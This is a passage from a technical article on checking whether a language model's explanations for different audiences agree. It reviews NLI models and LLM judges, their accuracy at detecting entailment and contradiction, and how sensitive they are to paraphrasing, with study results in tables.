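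With so few claims, changing one verdict also moves coverage by 12.5 percentage points for A and 8.3 points for B, so a difference between 0.625 and 0.5 on a single question means little.

### What a single score hides

It is tempting to combine the two rows into one number. In the example, 11 of the 20 claims are entailed, or 55%. Two very different pairs of explanations would get the same score:

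| Pair | A: entailed / contradicted / neutral | B: entailed / contradicted / neutral | All claims entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 5 / 1 / 2 | 6 / 1 / 5 | 55% |
| A is a faithful summary of B | 8 / 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 / 9 | 55% |
| A and B often conflict | 5 / 3 / 0 | 6 / 3 / 3 | 55% |

In the table's second row, the economist's text supports everything the pupil is told, but the pupil misses most of what the economist learns. In the third row, at least one reader is misinformed on about three points. Anyone deciding whether the pupil's text is acceptable would want to know which of these had happened.

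The F1 score, a common way to combine two directions, has the same problem. It is the harmonic mean of the two shares, which for the example is

$$F_1=\frac{2\times0.625\times0.5}{0.625+0.5}\approx0.56$$

Giordano and Razniewski used F1 to rank 20 models by how well their lists of facts matched reference documents. Gemini 3 Flash came first with 0.452, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.390. The documents supported only 64.0% of the facts listed by Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 88.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini 3 Flash scored higher because it recovered 34.9% of the reference facts, compared with 25.0%. When they had Claude Opus 4.6 reason for longer, its F1 score rose from 0.286 to 0.438, while the share of its facts that the documents supported fell from 85.3% to 76.9%.

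Subtracting the number of contradicted claims from the number entailed is no better, because an explanation with half its claims entailed and half contradicted would score zero, the same as one about an unrelated subject.

Models also seem to react differently to missing and conflicting information. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models an English Wikipedia article and one in another language, then asked the same question in both languages. When the English article lacked the answer, the closed models mostly found it in the other article, whichever language the question was in. When the articles conflicted, answers tended to match the article in the language of the question. A score that combined omissions and contradictions would have hidden this difference.

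The way results are combined across questions also affects the score. Suppose coverage is 4 out of 4 claims on one question and 5 out of 20 on another. Averaging the two shares gives 0.625, while pooling the claims gives 9 out of 24, or 0.375. *RefChecker* (2024), a tool for finding unsupported claims in model output, averages the shares, so every response counts equally. Averaging also makes sense for comparing audiences, because pooling would let the longest explanations dominate the result.

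For some comparisons, *RefChecker* instead flags a whole response as contradictory if even one of its claims is. That may be right for medical advice, but it makes longer responses more likely to be flagged. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of conflicting with the reference, the rule flags 19% of explanations with four claims and 46% of those with twelve.

### Health answers in four languages

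A study of health advice shows the effect of merging the labels. *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?* (Baris Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues, January 2025) put 426 questions to four models in English, German, Turkish and Chinese. GPT-4o sorted each answer into five parts, rather than splitting it into claims, and compared each part with the same part of the English answer.

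This avoids the search for matches, since advice on seeing a doctor in one answer is always compared with advice on seeing a doctor in the other. But GPT-4o has to sort both answers in the same way. If it puts a warning under individual considerations in one language and under professional advice in another, those two parts may look inconsistent even though both answers contain the warning.

GPT-4o could label a pair of parts as consistent, partially consistent, contradictory or irrelevant, and an empty part counted as irrelevant. The share of pairs that were not fully consistent varied greatly between parts:

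| Part of the answer | Inconsistent with English, across models and languages |
|---|---|
| Summary of the answer | 15–38% |
| Health benefits and outcomes | 31–63% |
| Guidelines and evidence | 38–78% |
| Individual considerations | 60–86% |
| Public-health and professional advice | 43–83% |

The direct answer to the question therefore changed much less than the material around it. An audience test that compared only the main conclusions would have missed most of these differences.

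Members of the team checked the labels by annotating parts from 50 sampled answers in each language. They often disagreed with GPT-4o about the kind of inconsistency, so the researchers merged partial consistency, contradiction and irrelevance into one label. Agreement then reached a kappa of 0.50 for German, 0.66 for Turkish and 0.71 for Chinese, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

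Merging made the labels more reliable but much less informative. Turkish answers often left out whole parts, such as guidelines or professional advice, and each missing part counted as inconsistent, just as a contradiction did. So the 60–86% for individual considerations doesn't measure how many patients would have received conflicting advice. The label "consistent" also covered some differences, since the English answers often gave more detail, and years or quantities sometimes differed between languages.

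Some differences between audiences are legitimate. Calvo-Bartolomé, Aldana and colleagues looked for disagreements in bilingual answers about the health of mothers and babies, and separated factual ones from cultural ones (*Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level*). The answer to "Who assists in childbirth?" may depend on the region, unlike the answer to "What is jaundice?", which should be the same everywhere. Their system shows the disagreements to a person instead of settling them automatically.

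### When one text both supports and contradicts a claim

An explanation can contradict itself. Suppose a text for a pupil begins "Higher rates stop prices rising almost at once" and ends "Prices usually calm down after one to two years." If the economist's text claims that the effect usually takes one to two years, the start of the pupil's text contradicts that claim and the end supports it. The tester needs a rule for such cases before counting, because the rule affects both coverage and the contradiction rate.

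Giordano and Razniewski tell their checker to answer "neutral" when the evidence conflicts. This is reasonable when the evidence comes from web pages and nobody knows which are right. In an audience comparison, the same rule would record a contradiction as an omission.

Schuster and colleagues' program finds the highest entailment score and the highest contradiction score among all sentences and returns the label with the higher score, provided that it exceeds 0.5. With scores of 0.90 for entailment and 0.88 for contradiction, the claim would be labeled as entailed, and the label would not show the conflict. In another version, the program combines the highest-scoring sentences for entailment and contradiction and runs the NLI model again on the combined text, so that the new result can take both into account.

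When Song and colleagues score newly written biographies, they count a claim as contradicted if any reference claim contradicts it, even if another supports it. Liu and colleagues apply a similar rule within a single fact, counting the whole fact as contradicted if any part of it is.

This is the safest of the three rules for comparing audiences, but it needs an exception for texts that correct themselves. "People often think prices stop rising at once, but it takes one to two years" mentions a false belief only to reject it. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* uses a separate "conflicting" label only when nothing in the evidence, such as a correction, a later date or a reference to something else, resolves the disagreement. A tester could use this label, count those cases in the contradiction rate and also report how often they occurred. The checker would need to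 see the whole text, since a correction may come several sentences later.

### More than two audiences

With three or more audiences, a tester may want a table with a row for each claim and a column for each audience. This means grouping claims that say the same thing, and pairwise matches don't always form consistent groups. Take these three:

- **Child:** "Higher rates bring inflation down within weeks."
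- **Adult:** "Higher rates bring inflation down."
- **Economist:** "Higher rates bring inflation down after one to two years."

The child's claim and the economist's claim each entail the adult's. If a program counts entailment in either direction as a match and puts all linked claims into one group, all three will be in the same group. The table would then show that everyone received the same claim, although the child's and the economist's contradict each other.

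In theory, requiring entailment both ways solves the problem. If two claims are true in exactly the same situations, and the second shares all its situations with a third, then all three are equivalent. But this works only with strict entailment and a perfect checker. Under the loose definition, one claim might make a second 90% likely and the second make a third 90% likely, while the first makes the third only about 81% likely. Checking errors also break the chain. If three claims are equivalent and a checker misses each match with an independent probability of 10%, the chance that it finds exactly two of the three matches is

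$$3\times0.9^2\times0.1\approx24\%$$

In those cases, the program has to override one verdict or split claims that belong together.

*MELD* (2026), a protocol for merging the memories of several AI agents, treats a false merge as the most dangerous mistake. Unless two claims are already filed under the same key, it merges them only if they are similar enough, a test finds no contradiction and their contexts are compatible. A data-retention rule for the United States therefore stays separate from one for the European Union, even if the sentences are identical. A contradiction test would prevent the error in the example only if it compared each new claim with every claim already in the group, because comparing the economist's claim with the adult's alone would find no contradiction.

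*Reasoning Consensus* (2026), which combines several chains of reasoning by language models, avoids chaining by giving a model all the statements at once and asking it to assign each to exactly one group. But the model still has to put the adult's vague claim in one group, and no single group can show that both of the other claims entail it.

For an audience test, it is simpler not to group the claims at all. Schuster and colleagues took this approach with Wikipedia introductions in up to 11 languages, translated into English. Their program compares each sentence with every sentence in the other articles, takes the strongest contradiction from each article and averages the results. It flagged the French article on *Dracula*, which disagreed with the others about the author's nationality. The same idea works with whole-text checks, where each claim keeps a separate verdict from every other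 audience's text:

| Claim from the text for the | Child's text | Adult's text | Economist's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | – | neutral | contradicts |
| Adult | entails | – | entails |
| Economist | contradicts | neutral | – |

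## How accurate are the models that judge entailment and contradiction?

Each cell in a table like this holds a checker's verdict, and some verdicts will be wrong. A checker's sensitivity to contradiction, which many papers call recall, is the share of real contradictions it finds. Its specificity is the share of other pairs it correctly passes. Either figure means little alone, because a checker that never reports a contradiction has perfect specificity but zero sensitivity.

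### How an NLI model chooses a label

An NLI model is a neural network that reads both texts as one sequence with a marker between them. Its developers train it on large collections of labelled pairs, such as the captions that Bowman and colleagues collected. For each new pair, the last layer of the network produces three scores, one for each label. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

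$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_E}+e^{z_N}+e^{z_C}}$$

Here *z*_E, *z*_N and *z*_C are the scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction, and *i* stands for any of the three labels. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The program usually returns the label with the highest probability, but a tester who wants a stricter standard can accept entailment only when its probability is above, say, 90%.

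Most of these models can run on an ordinary computer, and they always give the same pair of texts the same probabilities. They do worse on texts unlike the short, self-contained sentences in their training data. Many also have a length limit, often 512 tokens for both texts together, so the end of a long explanation may be cut off.

### How the prompt defines the labels for an LLM judge

In May 2026, Giordano and Razniewski gave their LLM judge a statement and some passages. They asked it whether the passages entail or contradict the statement, or whether its truth "cannot be determined from the passages alone". The judge replied with a letter and its reasoning in a machine-readable format.

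A large model used as a judge can read a whole explanation, work out what "it" refers to and follow extra rules, such as treating a claim without "usually" as stronger than one with it. But every verdict requires a call to the model, and the verdict may change between runs or after the provider updates the model.

The judge's verdicts also depend on how the prompt states the rule. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, using 900 answers that three small models wrote to factual questions. A person marked an answer as wrong if it contradicted a short reference answer or contained a false detail. A second person labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed closely (kappa of 0.81).

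The researchers then gave several judges two different prompts. One asked whether the answer was faithful to the reference. The other used the same rule as the human annotators, so the judge was not supposed to flag correct information merely because the reference lacked it. Adding up the results for the three sets of answers gives these totals:

| Checker | Rule in the prompt | Agreement with the person | False alarms | Missed errors |
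|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Faithful to the reference | 57% | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | No contradiction or false detail | 86% | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Faithful to the reference | 86% | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No contradiction or false detail | 88% | 54 | 58 |
| NLI model (T5-11B) | None | 47% | 468 | 6 |

With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged hundreds of answers for containing correct extra details, while Claude Opus 4.7 mostly accepted them. In a test with GPT-5-mini, giving the first prompt a clearer structure without changing its rule made no detectable difference, so the rule itself seems to explain most of the improvement.

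A reference answer doesn't entail correct details that it lacks, so the NLI model's result is less bad than it looks. The researchers used only the model's probability of entailment, which is low for both additions and contradictions. An audience comparison that did the same would count every extra detail for the economist as a conflict with the pupil's text. The comparison needs all three labels (entailment, contradiction and neutral), and the prompt for an LLM judge should state that missing information is neutral.

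### Claimify's check on 80 claims

Metropolitansky and Larson chose GPT-4o over an NLI model to evaluate Claimify because of a small test in 2025. They drew 20 random claims from each of their four extraction methods, labeled by hand whether the source entailed each one, and counted how often each model's labels differed from theirs.

| Checker | Text it compared with the claim | Conflicts with the researchers |
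|---|---|---|
| NLI model (RoBERTa) | Source sentence only | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| NLI model (RoBERTa) | Question, context and source sentence | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| GPT-4o | Question, context and source sentence | 5 of 80 (6%) |

When given only the source sentence, the NLI model often failed to identify what a pronoun referred to. It labelled "The programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998" as neutral because the source sentence used "it" instead of the language's name. Adding the context helped, but the input often exceeded 512 tokens, so some text had to be cut. The model also had difficulty with claims that drew on several parts of the context.

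GPT-4o wrongly rejected two claims of that last kind. It also wrongly accepted three claims, including one that linked the Curiosity rover to NASA, which the text never mentioned. The link is true, but a model judging entailment shouldn't use its own knowledge to supply missing information.

Five conflicts in 80 is a good result, but it is little evidence of how well GPT-4o finds claims that the source does not entail. GPT-4o judged about 96% of the claims from these methods faithful, so it would have rejected only about three in a typical sample of 80. If two of those rejections were wrong, it correctly rejected about one unsupported claim and wrongly accepted three. A program that always answered "entailed" would then have made about four errors, one fewer than GPT-4o.

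Another of their checks is closer to an audience comparison. GPT-4o decided whether a list of claims covered a given piece of information from the source, and the researchers reviewed 806 of its decisions. They disagreed with only 25, but in 24 of those, GPT-4o had counted missing information as covered. For example, it combined "Music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals" with "Dopamine is a brain chemical" and concluded that the list covered the release of dopamine. Such errors would inflate measured coverage and hide omissions.

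### Why errors multiply when every part must pass

A checker that must judge every part of a statement has more chances to make a mistake. *Atomic-SNLI* (Huang, January 2026) measured this effect using sentence pairs from Bowman and colleagues' corpus, splitting the second sentence of each pair into single facts. A small DeBERTa model labelled each fact, and a program combined the labels. The sentence counted as entailed if all its facts were entailed, contradicted if any fact was contradicted, and neutral otherwise.

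Huang also had the model judge the sentences without splitting them. The table gives the sensitivity to entailment and the precision for contradiction, the share of reported contradictions that were real.

| Facts in the sentence | Test pairs | Entailment found, fact by fact | Entailment found, whole sentence | Contradiction precision, fact by fact | Contradiction precision, whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
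| 1 | 8,767 | 91% | 90% | 94% | 94% |
| 2 | 881 | 49% | 81% | 79% | 92% |
| 3 | 149 | 21% | 69% | 71% | 89% |

If the checker's mistakes are independent, its chances of recognising each fact multiply, so the 90.6% measured for single facts should fall to 82% for two facts (0.906 × 0.906) and 74% for three. The measured figures were much lower, at 49% and 21%, so multiplication explains only part of the drop. Facts split from longer sentences were probably also harder to judge, partly because they lost context. For example, a sentence about a girl swinging rather high became "The girl is rather high", which no longer clearly refers to a swing. The 21% is also imprecise, since it appears to come from only 29 entailed sentences.

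The checker labels a whole sentence contradictory if it detects even one contradiction, so it found at least 95% of real contradictions but also reported more false ones as the number of facts grew.

Huang also tried adding up the probabilities for all the facts and choosing the label with the highest total, so a single mistake no longer decided the result. Sensitivity to entailment rose to 65% for two facts and 45% for three, still below the results for whole sentences.

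Reporting the share of claims that pass avoids most of this problem, but the problem returns if the tester asks whether an explanation passes as a whole. If a checker recognises 94% of entailed claims, a perfectly faithful rewrite with twelve claims would pass without a false alarm only 48% of the time.

### Asking for the evidence before the verdict

In *CLATTER*, Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025) tried to make LLM judges more careful by prompting them to work in steps. The judge splits the statement into smaller claims and searches the source for a passage that supports or refutes each one. It then labels the claims and combines the labels into a verdict, all in one response.

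In June 2025, they tested the prompt on model-written statements from three datasets, covering fact-checking, question answering and summaries. They compared it with a plain request to judge whether the statement was consistent with the source. With the prompt, four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained 3.76 percentage points on average. OpenAI's o4-mini improved from 73.2% to 80.2% on the fact-checking data, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 85.8% to 84.0% on question answering. Four ordinary language models gained about half as much on average, and all of them did worse on summaries.

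The researchers also added the steps one at a time, using 100 examples from each dataset. Averaged over the eight models and three datasets, the results were:

| Instructions to the judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge the statement | 74.1% |
| Split it into claims first | 73.3% |
| Also separate neutral from contradiction | 75.0% |
| Also find the evidence for each claim | 76.4% |

Splitting text into claims did not help on its own. The gains came after the judge also had to distinguish missing from conflicting information and point to the evidence. In a small manual review of two models, the share of claims for which the model correctly identified the evidence, or correctly reported that there was none, rose from about 70% to at least 97%.

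In an audience comparison, another model has already split the explanations into claims, so the request for evidence is the most useful part to borrow. It uses extra tokens, but it lets a program check that the quoted passage appears in the other explanation. A person reviewing a disputed verdict can then start with that passage instead of rereading the whole text.

### How well current judges find contradictions

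Most accuracy figures combine contradiction with other errors. The closest recent measurement of contradiction is in *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemini 3.5 Flash in June. The model labelled each of several documents as supporting a claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A case counted as a conflict if at least one document supported the claim and at least one contradicted it.

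Gemini found 90% of the 1,280 conflicts and correctly passed 98% of the 1,013 other cases. Its performance depended on the kind of conflict:

| Source of the conflict | Conflicts found | Other cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| Documents edited to state a different fact (ContraQA) | 91% | 100% |
| Ambiguous questions, such as ones about places with the same name | 84% | 100% |
| Web pages with opposing opinions | 94% | 84% |

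The researchers read 50 of the roughly 150 errors and blamed 28 on wrong or outdated reference labels. Another 11 involved documents that contradicted themselves, 6 were mistakes in inference, and 5 came from confusion over names. If those proportions hold for all the errors, the model's real error rate would be about 3%, not 6.5%. This estimate is probably too low, because nobody looked for wrong labels among the cases where the model and the labels agreed.

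These figures don't transfer directly to explanations. Many of the conflicts involve a changed name or date, which is easier to spot than a disagreement about how a mechanism works. The prompt also counted partial support as support, which is looser than strict entailment. On the other hand, the model had to identify both a supporting and a contradicting document to find a conflict, so its detection rate for contradictions alone may be above 90%.

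Current judges also differ in how strict they are. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, April 2026) checked 11,943 claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro made using YouTube videos as sources. Three judges compared each claim with the video's transcript, title and description. GPT-5.2 rejected 12.2% to 18.7% of claims, depending on the subject, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast rejected 3.7% to 6.5%.

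Most of GPT-5.2's rejections were for overstatement, meaning that the claim was broader or more certain than the source. On general-knowledge questions, it labelled about 1.7% of all claims as contradictions, compared with 1.1% for Gemini and 0.9% for Grok. The judges differed less on contradictions than on total rejections.

The judges agreed 80% to 95% of the time with two people who labelled separate samples of about 100 claims. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one of these people accepted. These may not all be errors, because the line between a fair summary and an overstatement is debatable. In an audience comparison, the judge's strictness would determine whether a text for a pupil that drops "usually" still counts as agreeing with the one for an economist.

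### When a judge relies on its own knowledge

A judge of entailment should treat the supplied text as true, even if it is false. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested whether GPT-4o-mini does this. They used true claims from Wikipedia and false versions of them, each with a document that supported it. The model scored how consistent each claim was with a document, and the claim that the document supported should always have scored higher than the other version.

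When the document was true, GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported false claim above the supported true one in only 0.2% of cases. When the document was false, it scored the unsupported true claim above the supported false one in 3.1% of cases. This is still rare, but the figure counts only reversals. The average gap between the scores for supported and unsupported claims also narrowed sharply with false documents.

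The effect can be much larger. In January 2026, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the correct reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told judges to mark answers against the reference. Half the answers matched the reference and half did not. These are the results for science questions when the replacement was a random answer of the same type:

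| Judge | True reference | False reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

GPT-4o did no better than chance when the reference answers were false. The most common error was rejecting an answer that plainly matched the reference. Accuracy barely dropped when the researchers chose replacement references that agreed with what the judge would have answered, which suggests that the model's own knowledge caused the errors. More detailed instructions, worked examples and a request to reason step by step did not solve the problem.

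GPT-5 was far less affected, so this may be a smaller problem with newer judges. The prompts also had judges decide whether answers were "correct", and that word may lead them to consider the facts. Asking only what follows from the text might work better, but the study did not test the effect of that change separately.

A judge that relies on its own knowledge can distort an audience comparison, depending on which explanation is false. Suppose a rate rise takes one to two years to affect prices, but a model tells both pupils and their parents that prices stop rising almost at once. The two explanations agree, so each entails the other's claim. The judge might still reject the claim because it is false, and the tester would then see a difference between audiences that doesn't exist.

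If only the pupil's text is false, the judge can make the opposite mistake. When it checks the economist's correct claim against the pupil's text, it might accept the claim because it is true and miss the contradiction. Checking the pupil's claim against the economist's text gives some protection, because the false claim conflicts with both that text and what the judge has learned. This protection may be weaker if the same model wrote the explanations, because it may have learned the same error that appears in the pupil's text.

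A tester can check whether a judge follows the texts by adding the same false statement to two identical explanations. A judge that does should still find that each explanation entails the other.

### People disagree about the labels too

All these accuracy figures treat human labels as correct, but people often label the same pair differently, as Riedler and colleagues found with neutral pairs. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed two datasets, LiveNLI and VariErr, in which annotators gave a label and a written reason. For each dataset, it compared four people who had labelled the same pairs.

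| How the four people voted | LiveNLI | VariErr |
|---|---|---|
| All four agreed | 22% | 44% |
| Three against one | 35% | 29% |
| Two against two | 23% | 23% |
| All three labels used | 20% | 4% |

Based on these figures, two randomly chosen annotators would agree on about half the pairs in LiveNLI and two-thirds of those in VariErr. Both datasets were built to study variation in labels, so agreement on ordinary pairs is probably higher.

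Some of the disagreement came from personal habits. In VariErr, one annotator labelled almost 60% of pairs neutral, and another 44%. Annotators could also give the same reason for different labels. In one example, two annotators noted that the first text didn't mention something in the second, but one chose neutral and the other contradiction.

Clear rules can reduce the problem. The two annotators in the study by Valjakka and colleagues worked from written instructions that separated missing information from false information, and they agreed well, though their task was also simpler, with short reference answers and only two labels. A tester can likewise write down how to treat a missing "usually" or an implied cause before labelling starts. If two people still disagree about a claim, it makes little sense to count the judge as wrong when its label matches one of theirs.

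### Agreement among judges is not agreement with people

Testers sometimes use several LLM judges and trust a verdict if the judges agree. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, August 2026) shows why this is risky. GPT-5.4 wrote legal assessments of 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) then compared each assessment with the court's own and rated how thoroughly it covered four steps of legal reasoning.

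The judges' ratings agreed moderately with one another (an alpha of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but their correlations with the students' average ratings were only 0.16 to 0.33. The judges therefore shared a pattern in their ratings that the students mostly did not. Similarly, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova found that two models made many of the same mistakes on finance questions.

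The students' ratings were also an unreliable standard. They were within one point of each other in 87% of cases, but their alpha was only 0.09, largely because most ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5 and so varied little. By a standard formula for averages of several raters, even a perfect judge could reach a correlation of only about 0.5 with scores this noisy, so the noise partly explains the weak correlations.

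The task was also quite different from judging entailment. When the judges only had to say whether a step was present, each matched the students 96% to 98% of the time. But nearly every step was present, so a judge could have scored about as well by always answering yes.

The judging task in the video audit by Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello is closer to entailment. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast agreed on more than 96% of claims, but Grok agreed with one of the human annotators on only 80%. Part of the gap arises because the judges accepted most claims in the full set, which makes agreement likely, while the human samples contained equal numbers of claims that Gemini had accepted and rejected.

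Measuring what share of contradictions a judge catches requires human labels for enough real contradictions. If 5% of claims are contradictions, a random sample of 80 claims contains about four, and a sample of 2,000 contains about 100. If the judge catches 90% of those 100, the margin of error is about ±6 percentage points. Planting known contradictions in copies of real explanations takes less work, but they must resemble the ones models produce, such as a changed delay or a reversed cause, and not only swap names and dates.

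## Do the verdicts change when only the wording changes?

A checker that catches 90% of contradictions between similar texts may catch fewer when one text is for a child and the other for an economist. Comparing claims across audiences works only if the checker gives the same label to the same content in any register. Researchers test this by rewording something without changing its meaning and running the checker again. They can reword three things:

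| What changes | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | "Loans cost more." | "Borrowing becomes more expensive." |
| The other explanation | "A higher policy rate reduces demand." | "When the central bank raises its rate, people want to buy less." |
| The judge's instructions | "Does the text entail the claim?" | "Does the claim follow from the text?" |

A tester normally uses the same instructions throughout a comparison, so poorly worded instructions affect the results for every audience. But the wording of the claims and explanations changes with the audience by design. If that wording affects the checker's verdicts, a difference in register will look like a difference in content.

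### Why accuracy hides most of the changes

Comparing a checker's accuracy before and after rewording can be misleading, because some verdicts change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. With two possible labels and *N* pairs of texts,

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{(\text{wrong to right}) - (\text{right to wrong})}{N}$$

$$\text{share of changed verdicts} = \frac{(\text{wrong to right}) + (\text{right to wrong})}{N}$$

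The two kinds of change cancel out in the first formula and add up in the second. The share of changed verdicts is also easier to measure, because a tester can count changes without knowing which labels are correct.

Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, measured both quantities on pairs of short texts from three early entailment competitions. A program paraphrased one or both texts in a pair, and crowd workers kept only the paraphrases that were grammatical and similar in meaning. The researchers then removed 52 pairs in which the rewording might have changed the correct label. The remaining 1,126 pairs form a test set called PaRTE. Three of the models they tested were transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models:

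| Model | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, reworded pairs | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 72.1% | 72.6% | 9.5% |
| RoBERTa | 83.8% | 82.6% | 8.0% |
| GPT-3 | 80.9% | 79.1% | 10.1% |

BERT changed almost one verdict in ten, but its accuracy rose slightly. RoBERTa changed its verdict on 90 pairs. By the reported percentages, 52 went from right to wrong and 38 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by the equivalent of 14 pairs.

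A medical model that answers questions about images is a more extreme case. According to *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026), it changed 74% of its predictions when questions were reworded and was still 78.7% accurate.

### When both texts change

When PaRTE reworded both texts in a pair, 12% to 14% of the transformers' verdicts changed. This case is the closest to an audience comparison, which checks whether a claim worded for one reader follows from a text worded for another.

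The evidence for the increase is weak. Only 122 pairs had two reworded texts, so 12% to 14% means 15 to 17 changed verdicts per model, with a margin of error of about ±6 percentage points. All five models in the study, including two older designs, changed more verdicts when both texts were reworded, but they all judged the same 122 pairs, so their results are not independent.

PaRTE may also understate the problem for audience comparisons, because its paraphrases weren't written for a different kind of reader. It also merges two of the usual three labels, neutral and contradiction, into "not entailed", so it can't show how often rewording turns a contradiction into an apparent omission.

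Even careful paraphrasing can change how strong a statement is. In the example Verma and colleagues give, the security costs of a summit are "expected to top" $150 million in the original but "will top" it in the paraphrase. The label stays the same because the second text in the pair mentions only a probable cost.

Verdicts that change when a claim is reworded are more likely to have been wrong originally. RoBERTa changed 5.5% of its correct verdicts and 20.9% of its incorrect ones. A tester could therefore reword a sample of claims, run the checker again and have a person review any whose verdicts change.

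An NLI model's probabilities may provide a similar warning without a second run. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. Setting aside the most uncertain fifth of the predictions reduced the share that changed under rewording from 12.1% to 5.7%, and the error rate from 8.6% to 3.3%. But those predictions were about medical images, and nobody has shown that the same threshold would work for entailment.

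### How much error comes from wording?

If a checker gets 80% of claims right, the other 20% may be claims it can't judge correctly in any wording, or claims it would have judged correctly if they were worded differently. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) developed a way to separate these two kinds of error in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*

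Their method needs several paraphrases of each problem. Let θ be the share of one problem's paraphrases that the model gets right. If we pick a problem at random and then two of its paraphrases, the probability that the model gets both right or both wrong is

$$P_C = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] + \mathbb{E}[(1-\theta)^2] = 1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]$$

where 𝔼 means the average over all problems. The quantity θ(1 − θ) is the variance of the model's correctness within one problem, so it is 0 if the model gets every paraphrase right or every one wrong. Dividing its average by the total variance gives the share due to wording. With an overall accuracy of *A*,

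$$\text{share due to wording} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]}{A(1-A)}$$

Three imaginary checkers, each with an accuracy of 80% on five problems, show how much the share can vary:

| Share of paraphrases right, problem by problem | Consistency (*P*_C) | Variance due to wording |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100%, 100%, 100%, 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 100%, 100%, 100%, 60%, 40% | 81% | 60% |
| 80%, 80%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 68% | 100% |

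The first checker fails on one problem no matter how it is worded, so rewording its claims would not help. The third can handle every problem but fails on one wording in five.

Srikanth and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 problems with 7,782 paraphrases written by people. The problems came from two tasks that are related to entailment but differ from it. In one, the model decided whether new information made a conclusion more or less likely. In the other, it chose which of two events better explained what happened before and after.

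On problems based on Bowman and colleagues' photo captions, RoBERTa had an accuracy of 84.6% and a consistency of 90.1%. By the formula, about 38% of the variance in its correctness came from wording. DeBERTa, a newer model, had an accuracy of 80.5% and a consistency of 84.1%, so about half of the variance in its correctness came from wording.

The researchers also had machines paraphrase the same problems. On three of the four datasets, RoBERTa was more consistent on these paraphrases than on the human ones, which differed more from the originals in vocabulary and grammar. PaRTE's paraphrases came from a machine, which is another reason to think PaRTE understates the effect of wording. But some of the human paraphrases added small details. The guidelines allowed "The man saved 10% with a coupon" as a paraphrase of "The man got a discount". The first sentence entails the second but doesn't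 follow from it, so a strict entailment checker should treat them differently.

With a three-label checker, the method needs to compare the labels directly. When the right label is entailment, the checker might answer "neutral" for one wording and "contradiction" for another. *P*_C counts these verdicts as consistent because both are wrong, although the first would be recorded as an omission and the second as a conflict.

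### Harmless edits and real corrections

A checker should react more to a corrected fact than to a change in wording. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this on programs that score how well a source document supports a summary. They compared each summary with a known error to a version in which a person had corrected the error, and to versions that GPT-4 had reworded, which were meant to keep the same facts.

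Several programs failed the test. QuestEval, which generates questions and compares the answers, did not score corrected summaries meaningfully higher. MiniCheck and UniEval, two models trained to score texts, often gave a sentence a lower score when it was reworded to express the same fact with a negation. For example, one edit changed a statement that someone "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day to say that they "did not realize" it wasn't. GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge, handled these edits better, although it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source.

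Even phrases with no factual content could raise a score. Adding one such phrase, "the document discusses", to the end of a summary raised the scores of four of the programs by about 0.1 to 0.15 on a 0-to-1 scale, roughly as much as correcting an error. Splitting explanations into claims should prevent this if the splitter drops sentences that contain no facts.

These programs seem to rely partly on superficial features such as shared words. Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small classifier to predict human verdicts from such features alone. All the programs did best on summaries that this classifier judged correctly and confidently, and worse on the ones it got wrong. This could be a problem for audience comparisons, because an explanation written for a pupil may share few words with one written for an economist even when the content is the same.

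### Seven edits to summaries of long documents

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein tried the same approach in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (November 2025), using summaries of science-fiction stories, human-rights judgments and computer-science papers. GPT-4o made seven kinds of edits to each summary: paraphrasing, simplifying, shortening, replacing words with synonyms, using a narrower vocabulary, introducing negations, and adding an unrelated sentence from the source. All the edits were supposed to keep the facts, so the scores should have stayed about the same.

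The legal summaries showed the largest changes:

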